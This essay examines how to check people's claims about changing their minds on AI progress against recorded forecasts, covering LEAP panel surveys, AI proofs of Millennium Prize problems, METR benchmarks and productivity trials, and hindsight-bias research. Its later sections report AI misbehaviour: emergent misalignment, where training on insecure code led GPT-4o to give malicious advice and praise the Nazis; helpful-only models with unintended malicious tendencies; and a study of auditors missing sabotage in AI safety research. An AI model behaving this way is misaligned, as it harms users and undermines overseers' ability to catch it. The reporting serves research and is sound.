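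The panel's record can't show which release changed anyone's forecast, because the two surveys were nine months apart. It can still be used to check general claims about the period. For example, the 11% whose forecasts fell by more than a level contradict the claim that all the experts now expect far more from AI than they did in 2025. The average probability experts gave to level 9 or above rose from 32% in the first survey to 35% in the later one, which multiplies the odds by about 1.1, although slightly different people answered each time.

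### The dispute over a LEAP question

An old forecast is useful only if people know what question the forecasters answered. As first released, the paper by Murphy and colleagues stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance that by 2030 the world would most closely match a scenario of "rapid" AI progress. But the survey had asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each of three scenarios (slow, moderate and rapid) as the best match at the end of 2030.

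The probability of rapid progress can be quite different from the share of a panel expected to choose "rapid". A forecaster might give rapid progress a 10% chance, and think that 80% of the panel would choose "rapid" if it happened and 10% would if it didn't. She should then expect 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 10% = 17% of the panel to choose "rapid". Reporting this as her probability of rapid progress would overstate it by 7 points.

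After critics pointed this out, the Institute corrected the report, which now gives the 23% as a share of panellists. It defended the question itself, saying that the answers can be scored in 2030, whereas people may never agree which scenario came true. That is a reasonable aim, but at least one superforecaster on the panel admitted answering the simpler question by mistake, and there is no way to tell how many others did the same.

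Critics also objected that even the "slow" scenario included a lot of progress, such as AI handling about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours. A panellist who expected less than this still had to choose among the three scenarios. The Institute agreed to make clear that its results concern which scenario is the best match, not whether a scenario comes true in full.

This matters to anyone using the question to check an update. A panellist who says in 2030 "I gave rapid progress 23%" may remember the number correctly and still be wrong about their prior. If their answer rises from 23% to 40% in a later survey, they may have changed their mind about AI or about the other panellists.

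A second argument concerned ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with human forecasters. The Institute's summary of a February 2026 report said that the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objected that this summary differed greatly from the full report. That summer, the Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had probably drawn level, though the results fitted parity better than outperformance. This doesn't establish that the superforecasters were wrong by two years, because drawing level isn't the same as winning, and a critic would first have to establish what the superforecasters had predicted.

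### Forecasts of AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one. In its second survey, LEAP asked experts for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, another by 2027, 2030 and 2040. The median expert gave 60% for 2040, but a quarter gave more than 81% and another quarter gave less than 30%.

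AI then did this much sooner than most of them expected. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians confirmed every step the next day with several proof-checking programs.

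The forecasts on record before these results look like this:

| Forecaster | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP median expert | By 2030 | 20.4% |
| LEAP median superforecaster | By 2030 | 20.5% |
| LEAP median expert | By 2040 | 60% |
| Dan Mayland, superforecaster | By 2027 | 2% |
| Dan Mayland | By 2030 | 40% |
| Dan Mayland | By 2040 | 80% |
| LEAP superforecasters, a later survey | Another Millennium problem by the end of 2026 | 10% |

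Mayland's 2% forecast for 2027 will probably turn out to be a good one, though it looks terrible now. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he explains that LEAP counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute does. The institute requires publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. For 2027, somebody would have had to publish a solution before the end of 2025, so his 2% mostly reflected the prize rules. If he said today that the Riemann proof had moved him from 2% to 100%, he would be quoting his record accurately but greatly overstating his update.

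The two-year rule also makes the other LEAP forecasts hard to interpret. Recognition by the end of 2030 requires publication by the end of 2028, so a panellist who understood the rules and gave 20% must have thought a solution by 2028 was at least 20% likely. They could have thought it much more likely if they expected the institute to be slow. The institute took seven years to recognise the one earlier solution, Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture. With the same delay, LEAP's question for 2030 would resolve as "no" even though AI solved the problems in 2026.

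The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, called Alpöge's announcement a moment of enormous historic significance but defended the "unhurried nature" of the institute's evaluation. The LEAP question remains unresolved, although the mathematics is settled.

Mayland's written reasons are more informative than his numbers. The biggest influence on his forecast was a remark at the start of 2025 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Mayland had to decide whether this was hype, and his 40% for 2030 shows that he took it fairly seriously. He was surprised that other panellists apparently had not. If he later recalls dismissing Hassabis's remark or being sure it was right, the interview will show that he is misremembering.

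A similar near miss happened with a LEAP question about regulation, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The survey closed on 10 June 2026. Two days later the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but the suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released them. Some panellists will probably remember having predicted "a government restriction". Whether they are right depends on the question's limit to initial public releases, which few people would remember.

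### Claims made after the Riemann proof

The 10% forecast for another Millennium problem by the end of 2026 is the best measure of how surprising the Riemann proof was, because it covers the right period and the superforecasters made it shortly before the proof. Williams adds that prediction markets also gave the proof low odds, and the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

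If the superforecasters misremember as badly as the Jerusalem students did about Nixon's trips, they will recall their 10% as about 58%. The proof would then seem to justify much smaller updates. Suppose one of them gave a 5% chance that AI will settle P versus NP, another of the Millennium problems, by 2030. Learning that an event with a prior of 10% has happened can raise this forecast to at most 50%. If the prior was 58%, the maximum is only about 9%. Researchers could easily test the panel's memory by asking them to recall their forecasts now, before anyone looks up the old answers.

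On the day of the proof, several people publicly described their earlier expectations. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes that somebody at dinner the night before had asked him whether an AI proof was still several years away. He had replied that one shouldn't be sure of that any more, since AI had already proved a weaker version of the hypothesis. He wrote this only a day after the conversation, so his account is probably accurate. But someone who gave the proof a 2% chance of arriving that month could have given the same reply as someone who gave it 30%, so we can't tell from it how much Aaronson updated.

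One commenter on his post wrote that the result had been "very predictable" and pointed to a series of confident messages on the same blog, as well as a bet with another reader that somebody would settle the hypothesis by the end of 2027. The stake was apparently a penny, so the bet is little evidence of anyone's confidence. The messages are much better than an unsupported "I told you so", because other readers can look them up. But they show only what the commenter believed, not that the result was predictable. A popular blog has many commenters with different opinions, and after any surprise the ones who turned out to be right have the most reason to speak up.

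Other people claimed that the proof had been a recognised warning sign. Williams quotes the AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that the Riemann hypothesis had been named in advance as "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Williams connects this to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), in which an imaginary AI turns the solar system into computing hardware to prove the hypothesis. If Yudkowsky meant this passage, it supports only part of his claim. Bostrom did pick this problem in advance, but his story is about how a harmless-sounding goal could lead to disaster. As Williams describes the story, it includes no estimate of how much more worried people should be when a proof arrives. Yudkowsky may have had other texts in mind, and a passage giving the probability of danger with and without a proof would settle the matter.

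Comparing an AI result to a famous earlier one doesn't report a large update, even if it seems to, because people can think an event is momentous and have expected it for years. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) compares the proof to Move 37, the move that made a Go program's 2016 victory over Lee Sedol famous. *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* (Howlett, 2026) cites a mathematician who compared the Navier–Stokes result with Deep Blue's defeat of Garry Kasparov.

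### METR's time horizons and a coding benchmark

The research group METR measures AI systems by the length of the software tasks they can complete, judged by how long the tasks take a human expert. A model with a time horizon of two hours at 80% success completes two-hour tasks about 80% of the time. When LEAP's survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The panel's median forecasts for the record at the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

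On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That horizon exceeded the public's forecast and nearly reached the experts', with more than seven months left in the forecast period.

The experts were predicting the record at the end of the year, so the Mythos result doesn't show that their forecast was bad. But they should have revised it as soon as the result came out. Suppose a forecaster gave a 40% chance that the record would end the year below 3.1 hours and a 50% chance that it would end above 3.4. The Mythos result rules out the first possibility. Dividing 50% by the remaining 60% gives an 83% chance of ending above 3.4 hours, and the early date of the result should raise this further.

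A forecaster with a median of 3.4 hours could now truthfully say "I expected about three hours" or "I didn't expect three hours in May". The first suggests a small update and the second a large one. A listener would need the forecaster's probability of three hours in May to judge which is right, and the survey didn't include that question.

The survey stayed open until 11 May, so anyone who answered in the last few days could already have seen the result. Other respondents may have known that Mythos was a powerful model before METR measured it. An auditor would need to know when each person answered and to treat early and late answers differently.

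An earlier LEAP survey produced a more striking miss. In November and December 2025, the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% for 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. One reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. The 2026 forecast therefore amounted to about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five, so a forecaster could fairly describe the error as either four years or three problems.

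The Institute had previously found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other benchmarks, which suggests they were underreacting to news about AI. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reports in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that the median forecasts in a survey about 2025 were about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue, and too high on public attention to AI. So someone who claims to have seen a benchmark result coming may be remembering correctly.

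### Named forecasters and their timelines

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some level, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. Well-known forecasters revise their timelines in public, so their claims to have updated can be checked against their earlier forecasts. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) compares the forecasts of several people who have each published at least two dated ones.

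In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland changed their AGI forecasts to later dates during 2025, then to earlier ones in early 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the forecaster Peter Wildeford also moved to later dates during 2025. Of the people compared, only Benjamin Todd moved to an earlier date that year. All of those who revised their forecasts between January and April 2026 moved to earlier dates.

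These reversals make it important to use a recent record. If somebody's median went from 2030 to 2033 and then back to 2030, they can correctly say that the releases of early 2026 changed their mind. A critic who finds only the oldest forecast will see no change and accuse them of exaggerating.

Timelines can also get later without any change in the forecaster's view of the technology. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has a 21% chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't yet arrived. The median is then about three years away. If AGI hasn't arrived a year later, the median is still about three years away, so the forecast date has moved back by a year. Some of the movement in 2025 may have been this drift. The revisions of early 2026 went against it, so they probably reflect a slightly larger change of mind than the dates suggest.

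The visualization links the turning points to different companies, with an "OpenAI/ChatGPT era" up to 2024 and an "Anthropic era" in 2026. This explanation is plausible, but it was devised after the revisions were known, and it doesn't identify a result that led any particular person to revise a forecast. The dates are also approximate, because the forecasters used different definitions of AGI, sometimes changing their own between forecasts, and the comparison rounds the forecast dates to four points in time.

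Guessing from someone's timeline how a result should have changed their view is also risky. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* contrasts Lifland, whose median for AGI was then around 2031, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. They disagree less about how fast benchmark scores will rise than about what the scores mean. If both expected a certain score with 80% probability, reaching it is no evidence for either view over the other, and both could honestly say that it hadn't changed their timelines. Each would be right not to update, though people who disagree about timelines often suspect each other of ignoring the evidence.

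Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast progress in 2025 about as well as those who didn't. Forecasting accuracy doesn't measure recall, so an accurate forecaster could still misremember what they believed two years ago.

### A change of mind that matches the record

Robert de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) is a good example of how to report an update. In August 2026 he wrote that he hadn't thought AI forecasting systems were close to human performance a year earlier, and that he now thought they were. He linked to his earlier article, which matches his account of what he used to think, and quoted it, including the statement that the best language models "still can't compete with the best human forecasters" on social and political questions.

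One reason de Neufville gave was that language models had solved important open problems in mathematics, after he had doubted that they could produce new insights near the edge of human knowledge. Another was that AI systems had matched skilled people on ForecastBench and held five of the top ten places in a public forecasting competition. He works with a company that builds such systems, so he has direct experience of them and an interest in their success. Neither the experience nor the interest affects whether he described his earlier view correctly.

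He gave no probabilities, so we know the direction of his update but not its size. He also thinks his earlier statement was probably true at the time. If so, he changed his mind mainly because the systems improved, and only partly because he had misjudged what they could become. If he had given a probability in 2025 that AI would catch up within a year, listeners could separate these two reasons and better judge whether to trust his next forecast.

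This case is weak evidence about memory, because de Neufville looked up what he had written, as people should. The claims that are easiest to check tend to come from people who have already checked them, so public claims will probably match the records more closely than claims made from memory would.

Forecasters who recorded their predictions still have to decide what their old words meant. In *Hurtling through 2026*, a forecaster grades a set of predictions with help from two AI models. One prediction was that AI would be able to make an original game from a one-paragraph prompt. The models rated the easier version of this prediction as probably met by games already on sale. The forecaster suspected that people had done more of the work on those games than the prediction allowed, but thought AI could probably meet the strict criteria if someone set it up well. Asking other judges is sensible,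 but in this case it still left a lot of room to read the prediction generously or harshly after the fact.

### Tournaments and community forecasts

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast long-term risks, including those from AI. The tournament ran from June to October 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so if a participant now says that ChatGPT transformed their view, their prior is on record. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the superforecasters' median date for advanced AI as 2060 and the experts' as 2046.

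The organisers surveyed some participants again between November 2022 and February 2023. The results don't directly measure ChatGPT's effect, because some people answered before its release and others afterwards, only part of the group replied, and the organisers did not reward accuracy this time.

A follow-up, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, scored the forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall. So a participant who remembers one group being clearly ahead is wrong about the overall result, although either group may have been ahead on particular subjects.

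Comparing the tournament with LEAP can easily give a false impression of an update, because the two projects had different members and asked different questions. LEAP asked when most of its own panel would agree that AGI exists, assuming that they do so before 2100. In spring 2026, its superforecasters gave a median date of 2047, 13 years earlier than the tournament's superforecasters gave in 2022. Its experts gave 2050, four years later than the tournament's experts.

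The same problem affects surveys of AI researchers, whose expected date for human-level AI has moved earlier over time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls it an open question whether this reflects real updating or an old habit of placing AGI some 15 to 25 years away. The review suggests that panels like LEAP, which question the same people repeatedly, may help answer this.

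Community forecasts, such as those on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make predictions, are easy to look up but hard to use in this way. One Metaculus question, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), is about AI solving a Millennium problem and publishing the proof in a peer-reviewed journal. With 14 forecasters, the median was December 2033, and the chance of a date before 2030 was 39%. With 18 forecasters, the median was August 2035 and the chance was 27%. Later, under the title *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), the question had 17 forecasters and a median of December 2035.

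The odds of a date before 2030 fell by more than 40% between the first two versions. Some of the original forecasters may have become more sceptical, but four or more sceptical newcomers could have produced the same change even if nobody else changed their forecast. An original forecaster therefore can't conclude from the median that "we became more pessimistic". The Riemann proof doesn't clearly settle the question either, since Alpöge worked with Claude and released computer code instead of a journal article.

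A larger Metaculus question, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020), had 230 forecasters and stood at 38% at one point before the 2026 results. A forecaster could have given 38% while expecting the next solution in 2026 or in 2033, so the figure can't be used to check a claim that the proof came surprisingly early.

### Forecasts of how AI progress should change estimates of risk

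People often say that a new model made them more worried about AI, or that it made no difference. LEAP's ninth survey, in May and June 2026, recorded forecasts that can be compared with these claims. Respondents estimated the probability that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than 10% of the world's population within five years, first assuming slow AI progress up to 2030 and then assuming rapid progress.

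| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 13 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5.2 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5.4 |

The percentages are the median expert's answers, and the last column is calculated from them. Suppose an expert gives these answers for 2100 and, for simplicity, sees a 25% chance of rapid progress and a 75% chance of slow progress, with nothing in between. Her overall estimate of the risk should be 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%. If progress turns out to be rapid, she has committed to raising her estimate from 4% to 10%, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

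A single model release would justify a smaller change, because it only makes rapid progress more likely. If a release raised her probability of rapid progress from 25% to 40%, her estimate of the risk should rise from 4% to 5.2%. She might well say that her view of AI had changed a lot and her view of the danger only a little, which would be accurate on these numbers.

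## Forecasts of research results collected before publication

LEAP could ask when AI would solve a Millennium problem because mathematicians had published the problems long before. But readers often learn a study's question and its result at the same time, so most readers of a new AI safety paper have no recorded prior for its result.

### Why findings look obvious afterwards

Psychologists often hear that a study only found what everybody knew and so wasn't worth running. Slovic and Fischhoff (1977), in *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, tested whether hindsight bias contributes to this complaint. Participants read a description of an experiment. Some learned its first result and estimated how likely that result was to repeat. Others considered both possible results and estimated how likely each would be to repeat if it came first. Those who knew the first result thought it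 more likely to repeat and found it less surprising.

This design avoids a problem in the Gurkha experiment, where the outcome could be a clue to what the passage supported. Suppose a study tests whether a fertiliser makes seedlings grow faster, and the first seedling does grow faster. People who learn this and people who only suppose it have the same information for predicting the second seedling, so their answers should match on average.

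*Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* repeated this experiment with 608 people and found the same effect (average d = 0.40), almost the same size as the average of 0.39 that Guilbault and colleagues found across hindsight research. The paper also repeated Fischhoff's second Gurkha experiment.

Published findings usually come with an explanation, which can make them look even more obvious. *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1995 experiment in which Wong had participants read about 12 studies of teaching methods. Some read the actual result of a study and others read the opposite. Participants rated the results as more obvious when an explanation came with them.

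Slovic and Fischhoff found that hindsight bias shrank but did not disappear when people had to explain how an experiment could have turned out the other way.

Munnich and colleagues tested for hindsight bias in two experiments, with 112 online workers and 166 psychology students. One group did not know the results of four published studies, a second group did, and a third also read explanations. All three groups explained how a different result could have come about, then rated how surprising the actual one was and how likely it was to replicate. Munnich and colleagues found little hindsight bias, and they suspect that explaining the alternative removed it.

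That is possible, but every group completed this step. Participants who did not know the results also had to explain why the actual result might occur, which may have made it seem more likely to them and so hidden the bias. The groups were also small. If participants were split evenly, a comparison on a single study would detect an effect of 0.40 only about 40% of the time in the first experiment and 55% in the second.

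In both experiments, people who found a result less surprising usually thought it more likely to replicate. A reader who wrongly feels they knew a result all along may therefore trust a single study too much and underestimate how much they learned from it.

### Asking experts first

In *Predict Science to Improve Science* (2019), the economists Stefano DellaVigna, Devin Pope and Eva Vivalt argued that researchers should collect predictions of a study's results before anyone knows them. The Social Science Prediction Platform, a website they helped create, lets researchers post a description of a study and ask experts for forecasts. If somebody later says that everyone knew the answer, the researchers can check what the experts predicted.

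Forecasts also help readers interpret studies that find no effect. Finding that a tutoring scheme did not raise test scores is important news if experts had predicted a gain of 10 points, but it mostly confirms what they thought if they had predicted no gain.

METR used this approach in a trial of whether AI tools make experienced programmers faster, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. After collecting these predictions, the researchers randomly decided for each task whether to allow AI.

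The researchers also gave economists and machine-learning experts a detailed description of the trial and asked them to predict the result. Most of these experts could earn up to $50 for accuracy, and about a third could earn up to $100.

| Estimate | Number of people | Effect of AI on time taken | Time for a task that takes an hour without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 34 | 39% less | 37 minutes |
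| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 54 | 38% less | 37 minutes |
| Programmers' forecast | 16 | 24% less | 46 minutes |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 16 | 20% less | 48 minutes |
| Measured result | 16 | 19% more | 71 minutes |

The programmers already knew their large, complex projects very well and accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so the slowdown is easy to explain after the fact. But the experts had also read about the projects, and on average they still predicted that AI would save a lot of time. Without those forecasts, many readers could have said it was obvious that AI would be little use to people who knew their code so well.

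The programmers' forecasts were better than the averages suggest. They predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, with correlations of about 0.6 between predicted and actual times. AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of the time. A programmer who says "I knew AI wouldn't help with that bug" may be right about the bug, despite having been wrong about AI's average effect.

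After the trial, the researchers asked the programmers what had happened, not what they had predicted, so the programmers' estimate is not a recalled prior. Hindsight bias in the strict sense can't explain the error either, because the programmers did not yet know the measured result. But the estimate shows that they had learned little from experience about AI's average effect. Their average estimate moved only 4 percentage points, from 24% less time to 20% less, while the measured result was 43 points away from their forecast.

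The expert forecasts can't show how strongly the trial should have changed anyone's mind about AI. Each expert gave only a single best guess, and one expert who guessed 38% might have thought a slowdown had a 1% chance while another with the same guess thought it had a 20% chance. The expert who thought 1% would have more reason to reconsider their assumptions. To calculate a likelihood ratio, the researchers would have needed each expert's probabilities for a range of results.

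### When newer results seem to rescue an old forecast

AI tools improved quickly after the trial. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimated that AI now reduced the time taken by 18% for the returning programmers (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment's signal as unreliable.

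The true time savings were probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and others refused to take part for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have made people less willing to work without AI.

METR's later evidence also points to large gains, although it measures different things. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This pilot compared two AI models, so it doesn't show how much faster people work with either model than without AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined a whole company. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026)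 reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. But estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

These results make it easy to forget that the 2025 trial changed anyone's mind. Suppose an expert predicted a saving of 38% in early 2025, lowered the estimate to zero after reading the trial, and now thinks AI saves 50%. Consistency bias could lead the expert to remember always expecting a large saving. The original forecast would seem to support this memory, and only a forecast recorded just after the trial would reveal the two large changes. The newer results do not make the original forecast correct, because it concerned the tools of early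 2025.

Another METR project could test such memories. From February to April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how much AI increased the value of their work. The median retrospective estimate for March 2025 was 1.3 times, the median estimate for March 2026 was 2 times, and the median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5 times.

Survey respondents gave the March 2025 figure from memory, and nobody had recorded their estimates at the time. METR's trial covered some of the same months and found a slowdown, but it studied different people and measured speed, which may differ from value. The respondents' forecast for 2027 is on record, and METR hopes to survey them again. If it first asks them to recall their forecasts, it will learn how well people remember their predictions about AI.

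### The survey before the emergent misalignment paper

In 2025, the AI researcher Owain Evans and his colleagues reported a result they called emergent misalignment. They trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that normally behaved well, on examples in which an assistant gives users code with security flaws and doesn't mention them. The model then sometimes behaved badly on unrelated subjects, for example by giving malicious advice or praising the Nazis.

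In an interview for 80,000 Hours, Qureshi (2026) asked Evans whether anybody had predicted his team's result in theory. Evans knew of no theory that had. He said his team had also run "a little survey" in which people tried to predict the result without knowing that the team had found something surprising, and the respondents did not expect it.

The survey is better evidence than people's later memories, but Evans did not say in his answer who took part, how many there were, or what probabilities they gave. Readers therefore cannot tell from his account how far off the participants were. He was also recalling the survey more than a year after the paper came out, although his team can presumably look up the answers.

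The missing probabilities matter because a person who gave the result a 40% chance and a person who gave it 1% could both truthfully say that they were surprised. If a rival theory of how AI models learn had given the result an 80% chance, the result would favour that theory over the first person's view by a likelihood ratio of 2, and over the second person's view by a ratio of 80. The second person would therefore have much more reason to take the rival theory seriously.

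Evans offers a partial explanation of the result. A language model learns from its training text what many kinds of character are like, and an assistant that is bad in many ways may be a more natural character for it to adopt than one that is ethical about everything except Python code. People who read this explanation may feel that the result was predictable, as Wong's participants did when they read explanations of teaching studies.

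Readers can test that feeling by checking whether the explanation also predicts the details. When the researchers removed the security flaws from the training code, the broad misbehaviour went away. It also mostly went away when the users in the training examples asked for flawed code, for instance for a computer security class. Weaker models misbehaved much less than GPT-4o when trained on the same flawed code. The first two results fit the explanation well, because an assistant that writes correct code, or supplies flaws on request, isn't acting like a bad character. The third is less obvious. Evans suggests that weaker models may not understand what is wrong with the behaviour, but says researchers cannot fully explain the differences between models.

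A reader who knows only the headline result can still write down forecasts for the follow-up tests before reading further. Meehl similarly proposed withholding test results at case conferences until the participants had made predictions. The forecasts cannot prove what the reader believed before seeing the headline result, but doing much better than other readers would suggest that the reader understood the phenomenon and wasn't just agreeing with an explanation.

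### Claims about results that nobody forecast

In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), researchers who recorded predictions of the outcomes of AI safety experiments beforehand were often wrong. Most safety findings appear without published forecasts.

Evans described a research result from the first half of 2026. AI companies train "helpful-only" models, which answer even dangerous requests, to measure what a model could do without safeguards. Some of Anthropic's helpful-only models turned out to have malicious tendencies of their own, which the company had not intended. Evans mentioned no forecasts of this result.

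A researcher who says this finding didn't surprise them may be right. The 2025 paper had already shown that training on one kind of bad behaviour can cause other kinds, so anyone who took it seriously had reason to expect something similar. But the claim alone doesn't show whether the researcher made the connection before or after reading about Anthropic's models.

People's earlier actions can help show what they expected. A researcher who had tested helpful-only models for malicious tendencies probably thought there was more than a negligible chance of finding them. According to Evans, people at Anthropic were using these models in their work without realising that the models were misaligned. This suggests that they did not strongly expect misalignment, although they may not have thought about the question.

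When people say a result surprised them, they are often more reliable than when they say they expected it, because hindsight bias makes them less likely to report surprise. Suppose 20% of researchers expected a finding and all of them say so. If a quarter of the other 80% wrongly believe they expected it too, then 40% say they expected it and only half of them are right. Everyone who says they were surprised is correct.

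Some people exaggerate their surprise. Researchers have a reason to call their own results surprising, because it makes their work look more important, and sceptics who have changed their minds may enjoy telling a dramatic story.

### Limits of forecasting research results

Surveys of experts are often small. If a team asks ten randomly chosen experts and none expects a result, as many as 26% of all such experts might still have expected it (the upper 95% confidence limit). With 54 experts, the limit falls to about 5%. Volunteers are rarely a random sample, so the true uncertainty is greater. A survey also can't refute an individual's claim to have expected the result unless that person took part and the researchers kept the person's answer.

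Forecasts may also be wrong because the description of the study was vague. Experts asked "Will training a model on insecure code make it misbehave more widely?" might imagine GPT-4o or a weaker model, training examples in which users did or did not ask for the flaws, and misbehaviour in one answer out of five or one in a thousand. If they imagine different experiments, they will give different forecasts even if they agree about how AI models work.

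Forecasters also need to know how researchers will calculate the result. In METR's trial, tasks took 34% longer with AI by simple averages. The researchers reported 19% because their main analysis corrected for task difficulty, and the tasks on which they allowed AI happened to be somewhat harder. An expert who predicted that tasks would take 38% less time was off by 57 points from the reported result and by 72 from the simple averages.

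The wording of a survey can also reveal the answer. Respondents may suspect that nobody would ask whether a coding dataset makes a model praise the Nazis unless it did. Evans's team tried to avoid this by not telling respondents that it had found something surprising. Listing the real result among several plausible but false ones would also make it harder to guess.

Teams may also run a survey only when they already have a surprising result, as Evans's team did. Suppose experts would correctly predict the results of 90 out of 100 studies, but researchers collect forecasts only for the 10 that they would get wrong. Experts would then appear unable to predict anything in the published surveys. Researchers can avoid this by collecting forecasts for every study in a project before running it, and publishing them all, including those for results everyone expected.
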